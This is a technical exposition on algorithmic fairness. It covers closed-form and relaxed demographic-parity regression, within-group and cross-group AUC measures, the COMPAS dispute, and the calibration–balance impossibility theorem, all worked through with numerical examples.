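The fairness guarantee holds for any base model and any data distribution. The expected KS distance between two groups' predictions is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller group's unlabelled sample. This bound is 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000. A separate accuracy guarantee requires the base model to be close to $f^*$.

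The experiments repeated a 70/30 split into training and test data 30 times on five data sets. Three of them appeared in the previous section: crime, law school and NLSY. The others are the final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students and the first-semester averages of 5,000 university students, both with gender as the protected attribute. With random forests as the base model, the mean squared errors and KS distances were:

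| Data set | No constraint: error | KS | Reduction: error | KS | Closed form: error | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| NLSY | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
| Secondary school | 3.59 | 0.45 | 3.87 | 0.07 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| University | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

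On average, the closed-form estimator had about 12% more error than the reduction method of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, but its KS distance was about 53% smaller. Neither is better on both measures, because the closed-form estimator is designed for exact parity while the reduction allows some slack.

The crime data allows a rough check of the theory. The average normalised crime rate was 0.35 in one group of communities and 0.13 in the other, and the groups were almost equal in size. The gap in means alone therefore implies a rise in mean squared error of at least about 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012, and the measured rise was 0.013. If the base model is close to the best one, a better algorithm could barely reduce this rise without a weaker fairness requirement.

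### Allowing a limited gap

Le Gouic and colleagues proved the formula for the smallest increase in squared loss under any fairness requirement that depends only on each group's distribution of predictions. Such requirements include exact parity and weaker ones that let the groups' distributions differ. The increase is the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the original distributions to distributions that meet the requirement.

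Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, cap the distance between any two groups' prediction distributions at a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For two groups, let $\Delta^*(u)=Q_1(u)-Q_2(u)$ be the original gap at rank $u$, and $\Delta(u)$ the gap after adjustment. The best adjustment does not change the weighted average $\bar Q(u)=p_1Q_1(u)+p_2Q_2(u)$, because changing it would add error without narrowing the gap. The new quantile functions are $\bar Q+p_2\Delta$ and $\bar Q-p_1\Delta$, and the adjustment increases the mean squared error by $p_1p_2$ times the average of $(\Delta^*-\Delta)^2$ over all ranks.

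The choice of $\Delta$ depends on the distance that $\varepsilon$ limits:

- $W_2$ is the root-mean-square gap across ranks. If it exceeds $\varepsilon$, the rule shrinks every gap by the same factor: $\Delta(u)=\dfrac{\varepsilon}{W_2}\,\Delta^*(u)$.
- $W_1$ is the average absolute gap. The rule is soft-thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount $\kappa$ from the size of every gap and sets smaller gaps to zero: $\Delta(u)=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta^*(u))\max(0,|\Delta^*(u)|-\kappa)$. The value of $\kappa$ is the one that brings the average gap down to $\varepsilon$.
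- $W_\infty$ is the largest gap at any rank. The rule clips gaps at the tolerance: $\Delta(u)=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta^*(u))\min(\varepsilon,|\Delta^*(u)|)$.

In the test-score example, the gap is 10 at every rank, so the three rules give the same predictions. With equal groups and a tolerance of 4, the medians become 53 and 57, and expected squared loss rises by 0.25 × 6² = 9 instead of 25. Keeping 40% of the gap therefore avoids 64% of the increase and, as in classification, removing the last part of the disparity adds the most loss.

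The rules differ when the gap varies. Suppose two equal groups of employees have predicted salaries that differ by 2 (thousand dollars) in the lower half of the ranks and by 10 in the upper half. Exact parity would cost 13. With a tolerance of 3, the results are:

| Distance capped at 3 | Gap left, lower half | Gap left, upper half | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ (soft-thresholding) | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
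| $W_2$ (shrinkage) | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| $W_\infty$ (clipping) | 2 | 3 | 6.1 |

The $W_1$ rule leaves twice as large a gap among the highest earners as the $W_\infty$ rule does, while the $W_\infty$ rule does nothing for the lower-paid half. A tolerance of 3 therefore means little until the developer says which distance it limits.

None of these distances directly limits the gap in selection rates. After the test-score adjustment to medians of 53 and 57, a threshold of 55 still selects 42% of A and 58% of B. The KS slack from the previous section limits the gap in selection rates but not the size of the differences between predictions.

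A developer can also add a penalty for unfairness to the loss instead of setting a cap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties for two groups. If the group is known, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared $W_2$ distance multiplies every gap by $p_1p_2/(p_1p_2+\lambda)$, so with equal groups $\lambda=0.25$ halves it. The other penalty uses total variation, which measures how much of the two distributions fails to overlap, so moving two predictions closer together doesn't reduce it unless they become equal. The solution therefore pairs people across groups, gives both the same prediction if $p_1p_2$ times their squared gap is below $\lambda$, and otherwise leaves both predictions unchanged.

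Generali Lince and colleagues connect the first penalty to an egalitarian view, in which everyone moves a little. They connect the second to a sufficientarian view, which gives full equality to as many people as feasible and accepts large gaps at the extremes. In their experiments on law school and crime data, the $W_2$ penalty gave the better trade-off even when they measured unfairness by total variation.

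### Parity at a few thresholds or in the tail

Some uses need parity in only part of the range. Charpentier and colleagues, who impose it at chosen thresholds $z_1,\dots,z_M$, give the best predictor on a grid of values as

$$f(x,s)=\arg\min_{y}\ p_s\,\big(y-f^*(x,s)\big)^2+\sum_m \lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_{s,m}$ is the penalty for a prediction at or below threshold $z_m$ in group $s$, and at each threshold the penalties sum to zero across groups. A stricter version also fixes the share of each group's predictions below each threshold, for example at a quarter, a half and three quarters, which makes the constraint a condition on quantiles.

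In the test-score example with equal groups, suppose a college offers scholarships to everyone with a predicted score above 60. Without a constraint, 16% of A and 50% of B qualify. On a fine grid, the charge is 12.5 for A and −12.5 for B. Raising a prediction in A from 56 to 60 adds 0.5 × 4² = 8 to the weighted squared error, which is less than the charge, so the prediction moves just above 60. Raising one from 54 would add 18, so that prediction stays. In B, predictions between 60 and 65 fall to 60. With these changes, 31% of each group qualifies, and the mean squared error rises by 1.5.

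The predictions now jump near the threshold, so two students in A who were at 54 and 56 end up six points apart. Charpentier and colleagues warn that such jumps can change rankings near a threshold and create unexpected incentives. Disparity also remains at other thresholds. For example, a threshold of 55 would still select 31% of A and 69% of B.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require equal distributions everywhere above a threshold $\alpha$. Their motivating cases include hospitals that monitor patients with a high predicted risk, and programmes that give housing or financial aid to top-ranked applicants. If a fixed share $\pi$ of each group must be at or below $\alpha$, the new quantile function for group $s$ is

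$$Q^{\text{new}}_s(u)=\begin{cases}\min\{\alpha,\;Q_s(u)\} & \text{if } u\le \pi,\\[2pt] \max\{\alpha,\;\sum_{s'}p_{s'}Q_{s'}(u)\} & \text{if } u>\pi.\end{cases}$$

Below rank $\pi$, people keep their original predictions, capped at $\alpha$. Above it, they get the same cross-group average as under full parity. If that average is below $\alpha$ at rank $\pi$, some people who should be above the threshold would be exactly at it, and no exact optimum exists. The method then raises their predictions slightly above $\alpha$, by 0.00001 in the experiments, which barely changes the error.

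The developer can fix $\pi$ or choose the value that adds the least error. With $\alpha=60$ in the test-score example, the best choice puts 24% of each group in the tail. In A, predictions above about 57 rise by 5 points, while in B, predictions between 60 and 67 drop to 60. This raises the mean squared error by 8. The table compares the requirements for groups of equal size.

| Requirement | A above 60 | B above 60 | Added error |
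|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 50% | 0 |
| Parity at 60 only | 31% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Parity everywhere above 60 | 24% | 24% | 8 |
| Wasserstein distance of at most 4 | 24% | 38% | 9 |
| Full parity | 31% | 31% | 25 |

Requiring parity only at 60 selects as many people from each group as full parity does and increases the squared error by about a seventeenth as much, but the selection numbers match only while the threshold stays at 60. Le Nhat and colleagues found the same pattern on law school, crime and California housing data. As $\alpha$ fell, the model moved from unconstrained towards full parity, its error rose and its overall KS distance shrank.

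### When the group may not be an input

All these formulas use each person's group at prediction time, which the law or a company's policy may forbid. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* gives a lower bound for this case. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, then

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_A+\mathrm{RMSE}_B\ \ge\ W_2(Y_A,Y_B),$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error within a group and $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the distributions of actual outcomes. A corollary is that the two groups' mean squared errors sum to at least half the squared gap between their average outcomes. In the test-score example, the averages are 50 and 60, so the sum is at least 50, and with equal groups the overall error is at least 25.

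The proof uses the triangle inequality. Fair predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and the distances from that distribution to the two groups' outcome distributions must sum to at least the distance between the outcome distributions. This holds whether or not the predictor uses the group, so the bound applies in both cases. If outcomes contain no noise, minimising the overall error subject to the bound gives $p_Ap_B W_2^2$, the same value as the closed form. With noisy outcomes, the bound can be weak, because it is a lower bound on total error, and the error from noise alone may exceed it.

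The paper also concludes that parity increases error less for a predictor that does not use the group than for one that does, when each fair predictor is compared with the best unconstrained predictor of the same kind. In one of its examples, the features have the same distribution in both groups, and the outcome is a score $v(x)$ with variance 1, minus 1 in one group and plus 1 in the other. A predictor without access to the group does best by predicting $v(x)$, which is already fair, so parity does not increase its error. A predictor with access makes no errors until parity forces it to predict $v(x)$ too, which raises its squared error from 0 to 1. Both then have the same error. In general, the best fair predictor that may use the group is at least as accurate as the best one that may not, because it could always ignore the group.

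One workaround is to guess each person's group and then apply the formula. In the test-score example with equal groups, suppose a classifier guesses correctly for 80% of people in each group, regardless of their predicted score. The formula then raises 80% of A's predictions by 5 and lowers the other 20% by 5, so A's average rises by 3. B's average falls by 3, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 4 instead of to zero.

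Generali Lince and colleagues describe the exact solution, which Divol and Gaucher found in 2024. It uses two numbers for each person: the best prediction without the group, $\eta(x)$, and a measure of how strongly the features indicate one group over the other,

$$d(x)=\frac{P(A\mid x)}{p_A}-\frac{P(B\mid x)}{p_B}.$$

In the resulting transport problem, moving a prediction from $\eta(x)$ to $y$ has cost $(y-\eta(x))^2/|d(x)|$. The cost is high when a person's features are weak evidence of their group, because moving their prediction does little for parity. Someone whose features favour neither group keeps the original prediction. The problem usually has no closed-form solution because it matches pairs of numbers instead of single ranks.

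Generali Lince and colleagues extended the solution to their two penalties and computed it numerically. On the crime data, their method matched or beat the 2024 post-processing method of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan and ran up to 28 times faster. Guessing the group gave a worse trade-off than the post-processing method on the same data. Their method relies on an estimate of $d(x)$, so the developer still needs data that records people's groups, even though the final model does not use them.

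### From fair regression back to classification

The averaged quantile function also gives the best fair binary classifier. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, showed that thresholding the best fair regression at one half gives the most accurate classifier under demographic parity when the group is known.

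The argument again goes rank by rank. Let $Q_s(u)$ be the probability of a positive label at rank $u$ in group $s$. The best rule under parity approves the same share of each group, starting from the highest ranks. Extending approval to the people at rank $u$ in all groups reduces errors on average if $\sum_s p_sQ_s(u)$ exceeds one half, and that sum is the fair regression's prediction at that rank.

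The same result holds for the lender's table from the first section. In both groups, the fair regression assigns 0.8 to the top 20% of applicants, 0.6 to the next 30%, 0.55 to the next 10% and at most 0.25 to the rest. A threshold of 0.5 approves 60% of each group, which is the demographic parity rule with 57 errors.

Gaucher and colleagues extended the result to the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approved people with a positive label) and recall (the true positive rate). The F-score is not an average over people, since its denominator includes the number approved:

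$$F=\frac{2\times\text{approved positives}}{\text{approved}+\text{positives}}.$$

To maximize the F-score under parity, the lender should approve a rank when the fair regression's prediction there exceeds $F_{\max}/2$, where $F_{\max}$ is the best F-score achievable under parity. Changing the objective to the F-score therefore changes only the threshold, not the fair regression. For the lender, $F_{\max}$ is 0.735, so the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.37. No fair prediction lies between these thresholds, so the lender still approves the same 60% of each group. Without the parity constraint, the best F-score is 0.747.

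## AUC within groups and across groups

The 0-1 loss and squared loss both compare a person's prediction with that person's outcome. But many uses of a score depend mainly on how it ranks people. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) gives several examples, including hospitals that triage patients by predicted risk and cities that decide which sites to inspect first. AUC, the usual measure of how well a score ranks, averages over pairs of people. The two people in a pair can belong to different groups, so a model can rank people equally well within each group and still make errors on cross-group pairs that mostly disadvantage one group.

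### The ROC curve and AUC

Suppose a bank has scored 100 past applicants in each of two groups, a and b. In group a, half have a score of 0.8 and half have 0.4. In group b, half have 0.6 and half have 0.2. The scores are calibrated, which means that a fraction $r$ of the people with score $r$ repaid their loans (the positive label).

| Score | a, repaid | a, defaulted | b, repaid | b, defaulted |
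|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. If the bank approves only applicants who score 0.8, it accepts 40% of those who repaid and 10% of those who defaulted, which gives the point (0.1, 0.4). Lowering the threshold to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gives (0.3, 0.7), (0.6, 0.9) and (1, 1). AUC is the area under the line that joins these points, starting from (0, 0). Here it is 0.75.

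The area under the curve equals the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counted as half. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 moves the curve right by 0.2, because 20 of the 100 defaulters have a score of 0.6. Of the repayers, 40% score higher than these defaulters and 30% tie with them, so the chance that a random repayer outscores one of them is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. The strip under this part of the curve has area 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. Adding the strips for all four scores gives the chance that a random repayer outscores a random defaulter.

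An AUC of 1 means every positive scores higher than every negative, and a score unrelated to the labels has an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

The bank's 200 applicants form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter. Changing one applicant's score can change the outcome of up to 100 pairs, depending on everyone else's scores. AUC therefore can't be split into a separate loss for each person, as the reductions approach requires.

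### Splitting AUC by group

Let $A_{ij}$ be the chance that a random positive from group $i$ outscores a random negative from group $j$, with ties counted as half. Two groups have four such values. When $i=j$, $A_{ij}$ is a within-group AUC. Otherwise it is a cross-group AUC, which Kallus and Zhou named xAUC.

Two thirds of group a's repayers (40 of 60) score 0.8, higher than every defaulter in group b. The other third score 0.4, higher than only the two thirds of b's defaulters who score 0.2. So the chance that a random repayer from a outscores a random defaulter from b is 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9, or 0.889.

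In the reverse comparison, three quarters of b's repayers score 0.6 and outscore the three quarters of a's defaulters who score 0.4. The remaining repayers in b score 0.2 and outscore nobody in a. The chance that a random repayer from b outscores a random defaulter from a is therefore 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625.

In group a, a randomly chosen repayer scores 0.8 and a randomly chosen defaulter scores 0.4 with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The two tie with probability 5/12, and ties count half, so the within-group AUC is 1/2 + 5/24 = 17/24, or about 0.708. In group b, the corresponding probabilities are 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and 5/12, so the AUC is the same.

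| | Against a's defaulters | Against b's defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| a's repayers | 0.708 | 0.889 |
| b's repayers | 0.5625 | 0.708 |

The score predicts equally well in both groups, but the base rate, the share of a group with a positive label, is 60% in a and 40% in b. A calibrated score therefore has to average 0.6 in a and 0.4 in b. In this example, b's scores are a's scores moved down by 0.2, which puts many of b's repayers below a's defaulters.

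Kallus and Zhou showed that the overall AUC is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P(\text{group } i\mid Y=1)\;P(\text{group } j\mid Y=0)\;A_{ij}.$$

Each weight is the share of pairs of that kind. For the bank, the sum is 0.24 × 0.708 + 0.36 × 0.889 + 0.16 × 0.5625 + 0.24 × 0.708 = 0.75. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical models, uses the same formula and points out that an overall AUC of 1 requires all four AUCs to be 1.

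Unless the overall AUC is 1, it can be high while the AUC for one of the comparisons it averages is low. In this example, the worst comparison is between b's repayers and a's defaulters. It has the smallest weight, 16%, because b has few repayers and a has few defaulters. If b made up only a tenth of the applicants, the weight would fall to about 6%.

### The measures and their names

Several groups of researchers proposed fairness measures from this matrix at about the same time, under different names. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, worked on models that score online comments for toxicity. Such models can learn to treat the name of an often-attacked group, such as "gay", as a sign of toxicity. For each identity they compared the comments that mention it (the subgroup) with all other comments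 (the background), using three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC uses only the subgroup, so it is the within-group AUC.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) drops when harmless comments that mention the identity outscore toxic comments that don't. At many thresholds these harmless comments would be false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) drops when toxic comments in the subgroup score below harmless ones in the background, which leads to false negatives.

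With two groups, BPSN and BNSP are the two cross-group AUCs. For the bank's group b, BPSN is 0.889 and BNSP is 0.5625. The low BNSP means that at many thresholds the bank would turn down people in b who would have repaid.

These three numbers replaced an earlier metric, pinned AUC. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the AUC after resampling the data so that each of two groups makes up half. The bank's groups are already equal in size, so its pinned AUC is 0.75, a single number that mixes all four comparisons. Borkan and colleagues also noted that pinned AUC changes when the share of positives differs between groups.

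Their fourth and fifth measures, the average equality gaps, compare people with the same label. The positive gap is one half minus the chance that a background positive outscores a subgroup positive, and the negative gap does the same for negatives. Both are −0.25 for the bank's group b. The gaps can detect a shift in scores that leaves the AUCs unchanged. If a's repayers all scored 0.9 and its defaulters 0.2, while b's scored 0.8 and 0.1, every AUC would be 1, but both gaps would be −0.5. None of the five measures detected a simulated subgroup whose scores had the same average as the background's but a wider spread.

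Narasimhan and colleagues extended the matrix to any number of groups and called the requirement that all its entries be equal *pairwise equal opportunity*. They also proposed constraining only the within-group entries, or only the cross-group ones. When raters choose what they rate, they tend to judge sports videos or cooking shows reliably but not compare the two, so the labels behind the cross-group entries are weak.

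For such cases they offered *pairwise statistical parity*, which ignores labels. It requires that, given one random person from each group, each is equally likely to have the higher score. The bank's scores fail because a random applicant from a outscores one from b with probability 0.75. The requirement is weaker than demographic parity for regression. The college predicted 0.5 for everyone in one group, and 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance in the other. Its predictions satisfy pairwise statistical parity, although the two distributions have no value in common.

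Another family of measures gives the probability that a random positive from one group outscores a random negative from the whole population. Kallus and Zhou call this a balanced xAUC. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) calls it pairwise ranking fairness, and calls the label-free comparison unsupervised ranking fairness.

| Comparison | Names | Group a | Group b |
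|---|---|---|---|
| Group's positives against its own negatives | Within-group AUC, subgroup AUC | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Group's positives against the other group's negatives | xAUC, BNSP AUC | 0.889 | 0.5625 |
| Group's negatives against the other group's positives | xAUC, BPSN AUC | 0.5625 | 0.889 |
| Group's positives against all negatives | Balanced xAUC, pairwise ranking fairness | 0.817 | 0.650 |
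| Everyone in the group against everyone in the other | Pairwise statistical parity | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Current work uses both kinds of measure. *FairPOT* (2025) measures unfairness as the difference between the two cross-group AUCs. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a check that flags any group whose AUC falls more than a set tolerance below the overall AUC. With a tolerance of 0.04, this check would flag both groups in the bank's scores, since each has an AUC of 0.708 against 0.75 overall. The overall AUC is higher only because it includes the easy pairs, a's repayers against b's defaulters. The check would therefore suggest that the model serves both groups badly, and would miss the imbalance between them.

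### Five constraints that generate the rest

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, showed that the label-based measures are combinations of five elementary ones. Write $R^a_1$ for the score of a random positive in group a and $R^a_0$ for the score of a random negative. With a as their first group and b as their second, the constraints set each of these quantities to zero:

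| Quantity | Definition | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | $P(R^b_0>R^a_0)-\tfrac12$ | −0.250 |
| $C_2$ | $\tfrac12-P(R^b_1>R^a_1)$ | 0.250 |
| $C_3$ | $A_{aa}-A_{ba}$ | 0.146 |
| $C_4$ | $A_{ba}-A_{ab}$ | −0.326 |
| $C_5$ | $A_{ab}-A_{bb}$ | 0.181 |

$C_1$ compares negatives with negatives and $C_2$ compares positives with positives. The other three walk around the matrix one entry at a time. Adding them leaves $A_{aa}-A_{bb}$, so within-group parity is $C_3+C_4+C_5=0$. The bank satisfies it although none of the three terms is zero, because they cancel. Cross-group parity is $C_4=0$. Equal treatment of both groups' positives against all negatives is a weighted average of $C_3$ and $C_5$, with each group's share of the negatives as its weight: 0.4 × 0.146 + 0.6 × 0.181 = 0.167, which is the difference between 0.817 and 0.650. (Vogel and colleagues use the name BNSP for this pooled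 version, so the same four letters can stand for two different numbers.)

Not every equation between two AUCs is a sensible fairness constraint. Vogel and colleagues admit only those that every score satisfies when the groups' positives have the same feature distribution and so do their negatives. An equation that fails this test would require the model to favour one group over an identical one. They proved that the equations that pass are exactly the combinations of the five.

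When base rates differ, pairwise statistical parity penalizes a score that ranks repayers higher and treats people with the same label alike. Suppose repayers in groups a and b are indistinguishable, and so are defaulters, but a has a higher share of repayers. Such a score will rank a's members above b's more often than the reverse. To satisfy parity, the model would have to handicap a's members.

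### The COMPAS dispute as a matrix

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and lower scores as low risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants scored 5 or more. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants scored below 5.

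Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge that the company's tool was racially biased, and claimed "accuracy equity and predictive parity" in its title. Accuracy equity means equal within-group AUC. Predictive parity means that defendants labeled higher-risk reoffend at similar rates in both groups, as they did in ProPublica's own tables (63% and 59%).

Kallus and Zhou tested whether equal within-group AUC settles the matter. They did not use the tool's scores, which take only ten values, and trained a logistic regression on the records of 6,167 people instead. They held out 30% for testing and averaged over 50 random splits. In their study label 1 means *no* reoffending within two years, so a high score is good for the defendant. (The paper describes label 0 as violent reoffending, but the size of the data set matches ProPublica's general file of 6,172 people and not its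 violent-crime file of 4,020.)

ProPublica's error rates allow the same comparison for the tool's own label of low or higher risk. The AUC of a two-valued label is the average of the share of reoffenders labeled higher-risk and the share of non-reoffenders labeled low-risk.

| Chance of ordering the pair correctly | Kallus and Zhou's model | COMPAS label |
|---|---|---|
| Both defendants Black | 0.737 | 0.636 |
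| Both defendants white | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| White non-reoffender, Black reoffender | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| Black non-reoffender, white reoffender | 0.604 | 0.537 |

Within groups, the model's AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants, but the difference is under two standard errors. Across groups, the model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as riskier than a white defendant who did in about 40% of such pairs. It ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as riskier than a Black defendant who did in about 19%. This gap of 0.21 is roughly seven standard errors. The gap is also 0.21 on the tool's own label.

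Both sides could be right about the same data. For a two-valued label, the cross-group gap is half the sum of the two differences that ProPublica reported, about 20 points among reoffenders and 21 among non-reoffenders. The within-group gap is half the difference between those two numbers, which is less than one point. Accuracy equity concerns only the within-group gap, where the differences that ProPublica reported nearly cancel out.

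Training directly for correct ordering with RankBoost did not help, and the cross-group AUCs were 0.599 and 0.827. The pattern also appeared in the Adult income data. A high-income Black person outscored a low-income white person 86.5% of the time, while a high-income white person outscored a low-income Black person 94.4% of the time, even though the within-group AUC was higher for Black people. On 1,000 German credit records, the gap between younger and older borrowers was 0.09, but the standard errors (0.05 and 0.03) are too large to conclude much.

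*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica selected people for its data, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%. The corrected rate is 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed with the correction. The label's AUCs depend only on those rates, so they should barely change either.

### Is a cross-group gap unfair?

The case that it is rests on four premises:

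1. Officials use the score to compare people from different groups.
2. Two people who will not reoffend have the same claim to be ranked safer than someone who will, whatever their groups.
3. A cross-group gap means that the score fails to honour this claim more often in one group.
4. The recorded outcomes show accurately who reoffended.

If all four premises hold, the ranking errors fall unequally on people who differ only in group. The third is true by definition. The first is plausible for courts and triage but false in some other settings, such as a music service where jazz and country tracks never compete for the same slot. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, gave the usual argument for the second, that the non-reoffenders in the group with higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

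The main objection is that the gap can merely reflect base rates, as it does for the bank. When the bank decides, nobody can know who will repay. The bank knows only each applicant's chance of repaying, and its scores report those chances correctly. On this view, premise 2 sorts people by a fact that no decision maker could have used. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that a model can be the best possible for every subgroup and still perform unequally across them, because the subgroups' data differ. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, adds that in criminal justice the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups. Anyone who objects to the gap between Black and white defendants on these grounds alone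 should therefore object even more strongly to the gap between men and women.

Raising b's scores to match a's would not fix the bank's ranking either. Adding 0.2 to every score in b gives the two groups identical score distributions, so pairwise statistical parity holds. But b's repayers then outscore a's defaulters with probability 0.75, while a's repayers outscore b's defaulters with probability only 0.667. The gap has changed sign, the overall AUC has dropped from 0.75 to 0.70, and a score of 0.8 in group b now means a 60% chance of repaying.

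 The objection succeeds on one point: a cross-group gap is not evidence that the model predicts worse for one group. It goes too far if it treats the gap as a fixed consequence of base rates. Keep the base rates at 60% and 40%, keep every score calibrated, and change only how much the bank knows about individuals:

| Calibrated scores | Within-group AUC (both groups) | a's repayers over b's defaulters | b's repayers over a's defaulters | Gap |
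|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the group's base rate | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 in a, 0.6 or 0.2 in b | 0.708 | 0.889 | 0.5625 | 0.326 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 in both groups | 0.891 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.094 |
| Perfect prediction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In the table, the gap shrinks as the bank learns more about individuals, and perfect prediction removes it. In the first row, the bank knows only each person's group, and every repayer in b ranks below every defaulter in a. This score is calibrated and has equal within-group AUCs, so it passes both tests in Northpointe's defence. The table supports Hardt and colleagues' view that the decision maker should bear the burden of poor prediction.

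A gap can also arise when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in a had a calibrated score of 0.5, while a third of b had 0.9 and the rest had 0.3. Both base rates would be 50%. Repayers in a would outscore defaulters in b 93% of the time, but repayers in b would outscore defaulters in a only 60% of the time.

Another reply is that the difference in base rates may come partly from the records. Arrests reflect policing as well as offending, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes about its own worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%. In medicine, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* treats a shortage of tests in one group as a source of wrong labels. If the records do account for some of the difference, the objection is much weaker. But premise 4 is also much weaker, because a cross-group AUC uses the same records to decide who counts as a reoffender. Bad labels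 therefore make the measured gap unreliable too, and it could as easily be too small as too large.

Kallus and Zhou conceded that treating the gap as a moral problem assumes "equipoise", meaning that a random innocent Black defendant and a random innocent white defendant should face similar risks of misranking, however common innocence is in each group. This is premise 2 again, and no statistic can establish it. The stakes of the decision are more relevant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, and that calibration matters most for a doctor reading a clinical score.

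### What calibration rules out

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the theorem behind this dispute. They considered three conditions on a risk score:

- Calibration within groups: among people with score $r$ in each group, a fraction $r$ are positive.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

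All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of positives and $y$ that of negatives, and suppose that balance makes them the same in both groups. A group with base rate $p$ has average score $px+(1-p)y$, and calibration makes this average equal to $p$. Rearranging gives

$$y = p\,(1-x+y).$$

Two different values of $p$ can both satisfy this only if $1-x+y=0$. Then $y=0$ and $x=1$, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

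The bank's scores are calibrated and its base rates differ, so balance must fail. Repayers average 0.67 in group a, which has the higher base rate, and 0.50 in group b. Defaulters average 0.50 and 0.33. By the same algebra, unless prediction is perfect, positives or negatives (or both) must average higher in the group with the higher base rate.

If the whole distribution of scores is higher in a than in b for both classes, as it is here, the two cross-group AUCs must differ. A repayer from b is less likely than one from a to outscore a defaulter from b, and less likely still to outscore a defaulter from a. The within-group AUCs therefore lie between the two cross-group ones. Kallus and Zhou's four AUCs for COMPAS also fit this pattern.

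The theorem still allows equal cross-group AUCs, because balance concerns average scores, while AUC depends only on their order. Suppose everyone in a scores 0.6, while members of b score 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. Both groups can be calibrated, with base rates of 60% and 50%. In b, 80% of positives then score 0.8 and 80% of negatives score 0.2. A positive in a therefore outscores a negative in b with probability 0.8, and a positive in b outscores a negative in a with the same probability, so cross-group parity holds exactly. Balance fails, as the theorem requires. Within-group parity also fails, because the AUC is 0.5 in a, where all scores are tied, and 0.8 in b. A developer who checked only the cross-group gap would miss both failures.

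Calibration does rule out *separation*, the stronger requirement that positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and negatives too. Separation would make all four entries of the matrix equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) restates the result as part of a broader one: passing any finite list of criteria never certifies that a model is fair, because some further criterion still fails whenever the groups' data differ. It also gives an approximate form, in which a calibrated score that meets the best $m$ criteria of separation has an average distance from the true labels of at most $1/(\sqrt{m+1}\,|p_a-p_b|)$. A calibrated score is never more than 0.5 away on average, so with the bank's base rates, 20 points apart, the bound adds nothing until the list reaches 100 criteria. Passing a handful of AUC constraints does not come close to forcing a calibrated score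 to be perfect.

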